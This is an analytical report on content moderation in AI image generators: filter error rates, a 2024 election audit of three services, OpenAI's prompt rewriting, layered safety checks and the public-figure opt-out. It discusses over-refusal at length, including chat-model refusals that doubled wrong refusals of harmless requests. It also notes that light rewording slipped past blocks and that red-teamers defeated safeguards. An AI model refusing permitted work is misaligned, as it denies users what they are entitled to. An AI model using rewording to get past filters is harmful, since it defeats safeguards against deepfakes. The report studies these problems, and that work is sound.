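To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the filter could wrongly block at most 9,500 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 0.095%. That rate is hard to achieve and verify. In a test on 2,000 harmless prompts, such a filter would make about two mistakes, too few to distinguish it reliably from one that errs twice as often.

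A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts overall can block a much higher share of prompts like those in OVERT. If 5% of harmless prompts look risky, and the filter blocks 30% of these and 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is just under 2%, but about three quarters of the wrong blocks fall on that 5%. A crime novelist or a sex educator would often be refused, while most users would hardly notice the filter.

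The base rate of abusive prompts matters just as much and varies between services. In January 2026, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* reported that 53% of more than 20,000 images from the chatbot Grok showed people in minimal attire. Some of those people may have been invented or may have consented, so this figure is not the share of abusive prompts, but it suggests a base rate far above 1 in 1,000. Shares of posts are a poor substitute for data on prompts, as the Canadian election study illustrated.

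If 1 prompt in 20 were abusive, the same filter would catch 475,000 abusive prompts and wrongly block 190,000 harmless ones. Its precision would rise to 71% because more of the prompts were abusive, even though its recall and false positive rate were unchanged. An operator could therefore advertise higher precision without having a better filter. The filter would also miss 25,000 abusive prompts instead of 500.

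A second check can partly offset the low precision. In the original example, the service could send the 209,300 flagged prompts, about 2% of its traffic, to a slower and more accurate model. If that model cleared 95% of the harmless prompts and flagged 95% of the abusive ones, the service would block 9,990 harmless prompts and 9,025 abusive ones, for a precision of 47%. Recall would fall to about 90%. Real gains would probably be smaller, because different filters often wrongly flag the same harmless prompts.

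### What each mistake costs

In the original example, the filter wrongly blocks about 21 harmless prompts for every abusive one it catches. This is better than having no filter if letting an abusive prompt through does more than 21 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. For sexual images of real people, the filter seems easy to justify, because a wrong block may delay a user by a minute, while a fake nude can spread to people the victim knows and circulate for years.

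A filter can do more good than harm overall and still be set too strictly. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which raises recall from 95% to 97% and doubles the false positive rate to 4%. The service now catches 200 more abusive prompts and wrongly blocks another 199,800 harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional catch. The stricter setting is worth choosing only if missing an abusive prompt is about 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a harmless one.

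A harmful prompt that gets past the classifier does less damage if a later check blocks the image, and blocking the prompt prevents less harm if the user rewords it or switches to an open model with no filter. A wrong block does little harm if the service explains the problem and the user can easily rephrase the prompt. It does much more if the service counts it towards a suspension, as Copilot warned it might with repeated violations. At 4.5% precision, suspending users after a few blocked prompts would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

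The two mistakes also affect different people. A user who is refused knows it and can complain, whereas the person in a deepfake may not learn of it until others have seen it. Counting complaints alone would therefore push an operator towards leniency. But wrong blocks can be unfair too, especially when they affect some groups more than others. If a service often refuses neutral prompts about race and religion, some users will find it harder to get pictures of people like themselves.

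These differences are a reason to set a different threshold for each kind of request. A strict threshold suits explicit prompts that name a real person, since few users have a good reason to write them. For prompts that put politicians in embarrassing scenes, an operator could set a more lenient threshold and rely on an image check and a label, accepting that some forgeries will get past the prompt filter.

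## The same request reworded: three image services in the 2024 US election

A filter can also be inconsistent. It may block a prompt one week and allow it the next, or block one wording and allow another that means the same thing. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI for both problems. They sent each service the same 400 prompts about US politicians every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024. OpenAI often blocked only one of two near-identical prompts. Stability AI nearly always treated such pairs alike, but it began blocking most of the prompts shortly before the election. StarryAI blocked none of them.

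### From headlines to prompts

The researchers wanted prompts like those people might write during a campaign, so they started from news headlines. They chose 40 widely read news sites, half rated high quality and half low quality, and collected headlines between May and July 2024 from the 31 that had working feeds. They selected 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, and four Democrats whom the press considered likely running mates for Harris (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear).

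Some of the possible running mates had received little national coverage, so to get enough headlines, the researchers took some about Harris and replaced her name with another politician's. For example, a headline about a Harris rally in Wisconsin became one about Walz. These altered headlines make up 54 of the 200, including all 25 about Walz.

The language model GPT-4o turned each headline into a prompt that began with "A photograph", kept the names, and added details of setting and emotion. It then reworded each prompt slightly. In one pair, Kelly gives "a passionate speech at a formal party dinner" in the first version and "an impassioned speech at a formal dinner party" in the second. The rewording sometimes changed the meaning. In the first version, Kelly makes a point against Trump, while in the second he is "addressing and opposing" Trump, which could imply that Trump is in the room.

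In some of the SafeGuider tests, software had reworded prompts to get past filters. The election prompts show how a filter handles ordinary differences in phrasing, because they were not written to evade one. But a language model wrote them, and voters might phrase the same requests differently.

The researchers used each company's developer programming interface to test DALL·E 3 from OpenAI, Stable Image Core from Stability AI, and RealVisXL, a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, from StarryAI. The results may not apply to ChatGPT, since in the OVERT benchmark the web version of DALL·E 3 refused far more prompts than the developer version.

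### Similar totals, different timing

Over 18 weeks, each service received 7,200 requests.

| Service | Requests blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,227 | 17.04% |
| Stability AI | 1,063 | 14.76% |
| StarryAI | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI blocked between 15% and 20% of the prompts in most weeks. Stability AI blocked almost none until late October, when its count rose in one week from about three of 400 prompts to about 255, or 64%. The blocking continued until two weeks after the election.

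The change mainly affected the four people on the presidential tickets. Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about Harris, Walz, Trump and Vance, and 31.5% of those about the other four politicians. Some prompts in the second group also named a candidate, including the one about Kelly's speech, so a rule based on candidates' names could explain much of the pattern. OpenAI blocked almost the same share of each group, 14.5% for the candidates and 14% for the others.

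Stability AI never announced the change, according to Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where the researchers work. The school wrote in its summary that the company went from "not moderating at all" to blocking nearly all the images. That exaggerates the change, because Stability AI blocked two prompts from the start and, at its strictest, still allowed about a third of the prompts.

OpenAI's decisions on individual prompts also changed from week to week, even though its overall block rate was fairly steady. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, 82% were blocked in fewer than half of the weeks, most commonly in just one. Content clearly mattered, but it did not determine the outcome for most of these prompts. If OpenAI had blocked a random 17% of prompts each week, only about one prompt in 800 would have been blocked in half the weeks or more, whereas 18% of the prompts it ever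 blocked were blocked that often.

Only three prompts were blocked by the same service in all 18 weeks. OpenAI always blocked one that showed Harris staging a coup against Biden, based on a Newsmax headline. Stability AI always blocked one in which Kelly's daughter removes posts about drugs and sex, and another in which someone accuses Shapiro of covering up sexual harassment. Both of these prompts mention sex, so a general filter for sexual content may have caught them whether or not they named a politician. The three prompts came from three different headlines, so the reworded version of each one got through at least once.

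### How often both wordings were blocked

The simplest measure of consistency is overall agreement, the share of pairs in which both wordings got the same decision. It was 80% for OpenAI, 99% for Stability AI and 100% for StarryAI. A service that blocks little will score high on this measure, because both wordings in most pairs get through.

Each service received 3,600 pairs of prompts, 200 a week for 18 weeks. Positive agreement, which leaves out pairs in which neither wording was blocked, was 25% for OpenAI and 96% for Stability AI. Greene and colleagues say the OpenAI figure means that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other 25% of the time. Their published totals fit a slightly different definition, the percentage of pairs with at least one blocked wording that had both wordings blocked. The approximate counts below are based on that definition and the total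 number of blocks.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings blocked | 245 | 520 |
| Only one wording blocked | 735 | 20 |
| Neither wording blocked | 2,620 | 3,060 |
| Both blocked, as a share of pairs with any block | 25% | 96% |
| Chance that a blocked prompt's other version was also blocked | 40% | 98% |

The last row shows how often a service that refused a prompt also refused a slightly different version of it. OpenAI did so about 40% of the time, compared with the 17% expected if the two decisions had been unrelated, so a light rewording still got past the block in about six cases out of ten. This would help a news desk with a legitimate request as much as someone who wanted a forgery, although OpenAI usually removed the politician's name from the prompts it allowed.

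Stability AI's high consistency score doesn't show that it can detect deceptive intent. Almost all of its blocks came in four weeks when it was refusing nearly every prompt about the candidates, and both versions of each prompt kept the candidates' names. Blocking any prompt that contained "Trump" or "Harris" would produce much the same consistency, but it would block ordinary portraits as well as images of fabricated crimes.

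It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's inconsistency came from the wording. OpenAI often changed its decision on an identical prompt from one week to the next, so it might have treated two identical prompts differently on the same day. Measuring the effect of wording would have required sending each version several times in quick succession and comparing the disagreement between versions with the disagreement between repeats, but the researchers report no such test. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, which describes an experiment with 8,700 images from three generators, warns that auditors need very large samples because the output is largely random.

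### Removing the politician's name

Greene and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's automatic prompt rewriting caused much of the inconsistency. At the time, OpenAI rewrote every DALL·E 3 prompt, and developers could not turn this off. All 400 prompts named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten versions did. Most of these used Vance's surname as a first name, as in "a man named Vance".

A prompt about Walz campaigning across the country became a request for "a Caucasian male politician", and Shapiro became "a male public figure". These phrases resemble the wording in OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT for writing DALL·E 3 prompts, which The Decoder published in *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder*. ChatGPT had to replace a named person with a description that revealed only gender and physique, even if the user had asked for no changes or misspelt the name.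 It also had to avoid revealing titles, so a "president" became a "politician" and a "king" became a "public figure". A name could stay if it would appear only as text in the picture. The developer version may have used different instructions, but the results were similar.

Rewriting a prompt can affect whether it is blocked if the filter reads the new text. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that when Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to its own customers, a language model rewrote each prompt before content filters checked it. The same prompt could be rewritten differently each time. If OpenAI's own service worked in the same order, its filter could block a prompt close to the threshold on one attempt and allow it on another.

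That order would also explain why OpenAI blocked prompts about candidates only slightly more often than prompts about other politicians, since names would rarely have reached the filter. The audit data cannot confirm this, because OpenAI did not return the rewritten text when it blocked a request.

### A miss, a catch or a changed request?

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of the prompts but differed greatly in how many prompts reached the image model with a politician's name in them.

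| What happened to the request | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| Sent to the image model without the name | About 82% | None found | None found |
| Sent to the image model with the name | About 1% | 85% | 100% |

Every deceptive prompt in the middle row is a miss if a study counts only blocks, but it would be a catch by OpenAI's own standard. When the company tested DALL·E 3 before release, it counted a request for a public figure as successfully handled if the system either refused it or changed it so that no public figure appeared. One test used 500 prompts from early users that were especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, later checks stopped 29.0%, 36.5% produced pictures without a public figure, and 0.7% produced pictures with one.

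For political deepfakes, there is a strong argument for counting a rewritten prompt as a catch. Most voters know Harris's face, so a picture of an unknown woman staging a coup is useless as evidence against her. Rewriting the prompt gives less protection to someone like the invented Mayor Orla Venn. Few people outside her town would recognise her, so a picture of another woman taking an envelope of cash could still deceive them if the caption named Venn.

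A prompt that leaves out a politician's name may still produce their face, since OpenAI's testers found that descriptions without a name could produce recognisable public figures. Greene and colleagues compared the wording of the prompts and recorded which ones were blocked, but did not report how often the finished pictures resembled the politicians.

Rewording a harmless prompt changes what the user gets. A teacher who wants a picture of Walz at a rally gets a picture of a stranger at one. InGuard's measure of "benign disturbance" could include such a case, but it would count as a success for the user in a study that measures only refusals.

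Automatic measures of meaning can also miss the change. Greene and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the original and rewritten prompts, and the weekly average never fell below 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. The scores were this high even though nearly all the rewritten prompts had lost the detail that made them requests for a picture of a particular person. A developer who relied on such a score to check that rewriting preserved the user's meaning would find almost nothing wrong.

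Blocked, changed and unchanged requests therefore need separate counts. If someone also checks the picture, a changed request can count as a catch when the original was abusive and as a form of over-refusal when it was harmless.

### Little overlap between the companies

OpenAI and Stability AI rarely blocked the same prompt in the same week. Their positive agreement was 10%, which implies about 208 shared blocks. Unrelated decisions would have produced about 181, so a block by one company barely helped predict what the other would do.

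Timing accounts for much of the low agreement. Nearly all of Stability AI's blocks came in four weeks, while OpenAI's were spread over 18. Even if Stability AI had blocked every prompt that OpenAI blocked during those four weeks, their positive agreement could hardly have exceeded 16%. The 10% figure therefore exaggerates how differently the companies judged the content of the prompts. A comparison limited to the four weeks would be fairer but still hard to interpret, because Stability AI was then blocking most prompts about candidates regardless of the scene.

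Overall agreement is even less useful here. StarryAI agreed with OpenAI on 83% of requests without blocking anything, simply because OpenAI allowed 83%.

The lack of overlap means a refusal by one company is a small obstacle for users. In mid-October, someone who wanted a picture of a candidate could use Stability AI, and StarryAI remained available throughout. Greene and colleagues did not study how many people switched services.

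### Blocking rates and error rates

The researchers did not label the prompts as deceptive or harmless. The set included prompts for images of a thoughtful-looking Shapiro in an office and of Harris staging a coup, and some prompts illustrated real events. OpenAI's 17.04% is therefore neither a false positive rate nor a measure of recall.

If 10% of the 7,200 requests (720) were deceptive, the published figures would be compatible with any recall from 0% to 100% for OpenAI. Its 1,227 blocks could have included all 720 deceptive requests, leaving 507 false positives, or none of them, making all 1,227 false positives. Only StarryAI's error rates are certain, because it blocked nothing and so had no false positives and missed every deceptive prompt.

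Error rates would also depend on what the operator forbids. An operator that bans all realistic images of candidates would count every prompt in the audit as a violation. By that standard, Stability AI missed 85% of violations, while OpenAI blocked or anonymised about 99%.

The paired prompts give a minimum error rate without any labels. If two wordings mean the same thing and deserve the same decision, a service that blocks only one of them has made one wrong decision. OpenAI blocked only one wording in about 735 pairs, so at least that many of its 7,200 decisions were wrong, or about 10%. The true figure could be much higher, because the service may also have made the same mistake on both wordings of other pairs.

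This minimum holds only if a block and a rewritten prompt count as different decisions. If OpenAI's only aim was to prevent pictures of real politicians, blocking one version of the request and removing the name from the other would both achieve it. OpenAI would still be treating the two users unequally, since one would get a picture and the other an error message.

By the same reasoning, Stability AI made at least 20 mistakes across the pairs, or 0.3%. The comparison between weeks suggests many more. The company blocked about 250 prompts for roughly four weeks and allowed them for the other 14. If the right decision never changed, at least about 1,000 of its decisions were wrong, which assumes it should have allowed the prompts throughout. If it should have blocked them throughout, about 3,500 were wrong. But the right decision may have changed. A fake photograph of a candidate can do more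 damage just before a vote, when there is less time to correct it, so a company could reasonably accept more false positives for a few weeks. This justifies the blocks before the election better than those in the two weeks after it.

### What has changed since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated the audit with the same prompts, and an exact repeat is no longer possible on OpenAI's service. OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 3 to shut down on 12 May 2026 (*Deprecation Reminder*), and its newest image models, released in November 2026, belong to the GPT-Image-2.6 family (*Changelog*, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI also replaced its general restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out, The Decoder reported. The audit's figures describe the services as they were in 2024 and are not a basis for ranking them now.

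The nearest follow-up is *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* by Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026). They tested DALL·E 3 in January 2025, two months after the election audit ended, and two newer models in March and April 2026. Their 8,960 prompts described everyday situations in 15 languages. Some concerned politics, but none named a politician.

DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those about Russia, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Each request was in a language of the place it described, so the results do not separate the effect of language from that of country. The newer models were less restrictive. Google's Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts in any category and showed no strong bias against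 particular countries.

These rates are not directly comparable with those from the election audit, because Urman and colleagues tried again after a refusal, up to five times per image, while Greene and colleagues recorded one decision per prompt each week. Retrying hides some refusals that an ordinary user would encounter, especially when a service's decisions vary between attempts.

Urman and colleagues also found that rewriting could change much more than a name. DALL·E 3 rewrote a request for an opposition politician in Australia as a scene with the Sydney Opera House and a koala. To test whether such additions affected the pictures, the researchers gave two open image models that don't rewrite prompts both the original prompts and versions rewritten by GPT-Image-1.5's system. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images, so the rewriting was itself a source of stereotypes.

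Regular monitoring is further advanced for chatbots. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks language models every two weeks to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 topics. The system detected several changes that the companies had not announced, including an August 2025 rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel. Shapiro has called for similar "ongoing public-interest audits" of widely used AI services.

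Such audits depend on information that companies can withdraw. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI, which also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 its service stopped returning the rewritten prompts. An auditor can still count xAI's refusals, but would have to look for the politician in the finished picture to find out whether xAI had removed the name from the prompt.

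## The prompt filter as one layer: OpenAI's image generators

Each check added after a prompt filter can stop abusive images that the filter missed, but it can also block harmless requests. Error rates for the whole series of checks are therefore a better measure of a service than those of its prompt filter alone. OpenAI has published some of these rates in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models.

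### The layers since DALL·E 3

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 with five safeguards around the image model. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for the model. Classifiers checked the messages between ChatGPT and the user, word lists covered several categories, and prompt rewriting removed public figures' names. Other classifiers checked the finished image.

OpenAI justified the image check by pointing to a weakness its testers had found in text checks. Some harmless words describe things that look just like forbidden content, so a prompt that uses them can pass the text check and still produce a picture that breaks the rules.

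An image check helps less if it repeats the prompt filter's mistakes. OpenAI's first attempt at a classifier for sexually suggestive images risked this, because the company labelled the training pictures mainly by running a text filter on their prompts. If the filter missed a disguised request, the resulting picture would have been labelled safe. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that examines the image itself, choosing the cutoff after people had checked 1,024 pictures. Among early users' pictures, the share of suggestive images that the classifier caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

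The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI made training examples by pasting suggestive images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It pasted harmless patches into other pictures so that the classifier would not learn to detect pasting instead of offensive content. It also began checking three sections of each picture separately. On 64 difficult images, these changes raised the number caught from 31 to 50.

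When its classifier flagged something, DALL·E 3 could rerun the prompt and steer the picture away from the flagged content instead of refusing. This was useful for innocent prompts, such as one for a picnic, that occasionally produced suggestive pictures because of a fault in the model. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time.

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into the GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three main layers:

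- The chat model can refuse before it calls the image tool.
- After the call, classifiers can block the prompt or an uploaded picture.
- After generation, classifiers look for child sexual abuse material, and a "reasoning monitor" (a model trained to apply OpenAI's policies) judges the picture.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps this order and uses one monitor to check both the inputs and the finished picture. This may make the errors at the two points more alike, because a monitor that misapplies a policy to the inputs will probably misapply it to the picture too.

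### How two checks combine

Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of abusive requests and an image check misses 10%. A user gets an abusive picture only if both checks miss. Out of 1,000 abusive requests, 200 pass the prompt filter. If the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the image check misses 10% of those 200. Users then receive 20 abusive pictures, a combined miss rate of 2%.

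The checks may instead fail on the same requests. All 100 requests that the image check misses would then be among the 200 that passed the prompt filter, and the combined miss rate would be 10%. In that case, the prompt filter would save computing but would not catch any requests that the image check misses.

The combined miss rate is m × c, where m is the prompt filter's miss rate and c is the image check's miss rate on the requests that the filter missed. In this example, the image check's overall miss rate is 10%, but c could be anything from 0% to 50%, so an operator has to test the two checks together to measure it.

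A second check can add false positives, because either check can block a harmless request. If the prompt filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the image check 1%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%. If the image check wrongly blocks only requests that the prompt filter also blocks, the rate stays at 2%. The more the two checks' errors overlap, the more harmful requests the system misses and the fewer harmless ones it refuses.

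The trade-off again depends on how rare abuse is. On a service with 10 million requests, 10,000 of them abusive, adding this image check would stop another 1,800 abusive requests if its errors were independent of the prompt filter's. It would also block about 97,900 more harmless requests, or about 54 for each additional abusive request stopped.

### Do OpenAI's checks miss the same images?

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test of the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images in all its safety categories and generated the images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then recorded which of the violating images each check would have caught.

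OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in "thinking" mode, where the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's counts.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
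| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, if errors overlapped fully | 12.7% | 23.1% |

The two checks' errors were close to independent. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating images. The prompt check, though the weaker of the two, caught 60 of them, or 69%, which is slightly below its usual 77.2%.

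Users would have received a violating image in 0.8% of attempts in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode, even though the checks had lower recall in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, so it produced far fewer violating images to begin with. The remaining violating images may have been harder cases, which would explain why both checks caught a smaller share.

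These figures count an image as violating only if the grader recognises it as such. If the grader and both checks miss the same violating image, it is counted as safe. The two checks' errors could therefore overlap more than the table suggests.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported only combined results for all the layers. It again used prompts meant to produce violating images, and tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test.

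OpenAI found none of these differences in unsafe images statistically significant, and the results by category show why. On sexual prompts, the rate was 0.52% for Sunburst and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe image from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0.

The categories also differ in how much their unsafe rates depend on the grader's accuracy. Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones. Another 90.4% of the political prompts produced an image that the grader labeled safe, and 0.35% produced an unsafe one. If the grader had wrongly passed 2% of the images it labeled safe, the true unsafe rate for political prompts would be about 2.2%, six times the published figure. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors.

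### What the chat model's refusals add

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate for harmless requests wrongly refused. The standard-mode test of Images 2.0 included 2,427 images that broke no rule, so OpenAI could have calculated a rate for that test by counting how many of them its checks would have blocked. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that even with moderation set to "low", the programming interface refused image requests that ChatGPT always accepted. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is.

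The GPT-4o card does report wrong refusals. OpenAI used three sets of test prompts. For the first, it recruited vetted outside testers, some through the data company Scale AI, to try to get around the safeguards, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. For the second, it generated thousands of artificial conversations from its own policies, with and without uploaded pictures. The third was a set of text prompts "reflecting real-world scenarios" from different safety categories.

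OpenAI ran each set with and without the chat model's refusals. The table converts its scores into error rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, without chat refusals | Unsafe output, with them | Wrong refusals, without chat refusals | Wrong refusals, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

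On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe output but more than doubled the wrong refusals. Most of both changes came from violent, abusive and hateful content, where unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrong refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe output fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and wrong refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%.

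In the OVERT results, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused far more harmless prompts than the developer version. The GPT-4o card supports one explanation, that a chat model able to decline requests adds its own false positives to those of the filters behind it. But GPT-4o is a different system, so the card doesn't show whether this happened with DALL·E 3.

Oddly, unsafe output was more common on the real-world prompts than on prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards. This may be because ordinary wording triggers fewer checks, which would also fit the very low rate of wrong refusals. The real-world set must have contained many risky prompts, or OpenAI must have calculated the rate only on prompts that broke its rules, because it is hard to believe that about one in fourteen everyday requests produced a forbidden image.

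OpenAI does not define the denominators, so readers cannot calculate a net benefit by subtracting wrong refusals from prevented harm. The scores are also not simple counts of prompts. For instructions on illegal activities, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on a set of 25 examples, where a single failure would have produced 0.96. OpenAI may have averaged the scores over repeated runs.

Replaying recorded conversations also leaves out what users would try after a refusal, because the prompts stay the same whatever the new system does.

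Even very small error rates affect many people at OpenAI's scale. In November 2026 the company released a newer version of its image generator with its own system card, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its services. If the number of harmless requests were about the same and the 0.7% rate from 2025 still applied, the service would wrongly refuse about 28 million harmless requests a week.

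### Uploaded photos and children

A user who uploads a photo can ask for a deepfake without naming anyone. "Show this woman taking an envelope of cash" is harmless if the woman is a paid actor, but harmful if she is a mayor. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell these requests apart, and a check of the photo alone finds an ordinary portrait. By Images 2.5, OpenAI's safeguards included analyzing the photo and prompt together to look for malicious edits.

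When GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photos of children, whatever the prompt. Users could still generate realistic children from text, subject to the other policies. OpenAI also checked every upload with software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, which compares images with known child abuse material. It rejected confirmed matches, reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and banned the account.

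The ban on edits depends on recognising a child. OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into photos with a realistic child, photos with only realistic adults, and pictures with no realistic person. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images.

| Label | Images in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |
| Realistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |

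The classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 children. It also labelled about 270 other pictures as children, so roughly one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. OpenAI says that it chose this balance deliberately and that the mistakes may include younger-looking adults. But the classifier gave a wrong label to only about 206 adults, so at least 60 or so of the false "child" labels must have gone to drawings or other pictures without a realistic person.

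Children appear in more than a quarter of the test images. If they are rarer among real uploads, a larger share of the blocked edits will involve adults than in the test. That may be acceptable, because a missed edit could help produce abuse material, which is worse than wrongly stopping someone from editing a holiday photo.

OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, including extra protections around self-harm and extremist content. It can therefore block a prompt from a teenager that it would allow from an adult.

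### Consent and purpose at the image check

An image check can confirm that a picture shows nudity or looks like a photograph, and it may recognise a face if it has a suitable reference picture. But the picture contains no more evidence than the prompt does that the person shown consented.

The picture doesn't show the user's purpose either, since the satirist, the news desk and the forger could all receive the same image of the mayor. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with bullying, which users may carry out "in ways that would only be apparent to the intended recipient".

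For such requests, the prompt filter and the image check lack the same information, so their misses will overlap. The near-independence that OpenAI measured across all its categories is therefore not a reliable estimate for deepfakes of a private person or of a plausible political scene. OpenAI's grader also had no more information about the user's purpose than the checks did, so the recall figures would leave out many of these failures.

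A service can also look at patterns across an account's requests, which may reveal a purpose that no single prompt or picture does.

### Public figures: from a ban to an opt-out

OpenAI's rule for public figures was once one of its easiest to apply, because it did not depend on the user's purpose. For DALL·E 3, the company tried to prevent every image of a public figure. After an early trial, it extended its list of names, had ChatGPT refuse requests for them, and built a classifier to remove recognisable figures from the output.

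The same rule applied during the 2024 US election. That November, OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests (over 8,000 a day) for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day.

The count of about 250,000 refusals is not a measure of how well the filter worked, because OpenAI did not say how many requests got through. About 2,500 would have succeeded if 99% of all such requests were refused, and 250,000 if half were. One person who tried twenty wordings may also account for twenty of the refusals.

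The number of refusals also doesn't measure how many people wanted to deceive anyone, because a request for Harris on a birthday card counted the same as one for a forged arrest photo.

In March 2025 OpenAI changed the rule to let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out, subject to its policies on erotic, violent and hateful images and other harmful content. The company still tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors. OpenAI argued that the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

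The change removed many false positives that a news desk or a satirist would notice, but it also made filtering harder. Under the old rule, a famous name was enough to refuse a prompt, whereas the new rule requires a judgement about the scene. A request for Harris giving a speech was a violation in October 2024 and acceptable six months later, so refusal rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

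An opt-out leaves it to the person depicted to fill in a form. Like any register of protected names, it helps only people who know beforehand that they are at risk.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the new rules in October 2025 by asking six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), ChatGPT allowed about half of them, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. xAI's Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest in the Tow Center's testing, but after a new release that month it produced realistic images of Trump, Biden and Swift, among others.

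The test measured how permissive each service was, not how often it erred. CJR does not explain why ChatGPT accepted prompts about some people and refused prompts about others. Some of the people it refused to depict may have opted out, or the filter may have been as erratic as DALL·E 3's was in the election audit.

OpenAI's products differed sharply. Its new video app, Sora, was highly restricted and would show a real person only if the user tagged that person's "cameo", a likeness the person had uploaded for others to use. OpenAI told CJR that realistic video and audio raised particular concerns about likeness and deception. A cameo gives the service a record of consent, which neither a prompt nor a finished picture contains. But people who agree to appear in others' videos have not agreed to every scene. The safeguard could also fail in other ways, and Reality Defender, a company that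 detects AI-generated media, made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

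## False news and election images: tests of 2026 services

Consent records can protect people whose likeness appears in an image, but many false election images show no real person. A picture of an invented person pushing stacks of ballots into a drop box, or a forged government memo, can support a lie about an election without naming a candidate. In tests since 2024, how a service handled requests about named politicians has poorly predicted how it handled requests for images like these.

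### Candidates and ballots in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested four image generators in February 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about the US presidential election, half for images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation and half for scenes that could suggest fraud or intimidation at the polls. The generators produced misleading images in 41% of the 160 runs.

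| Generator | Candidate scenes | Voting scenes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

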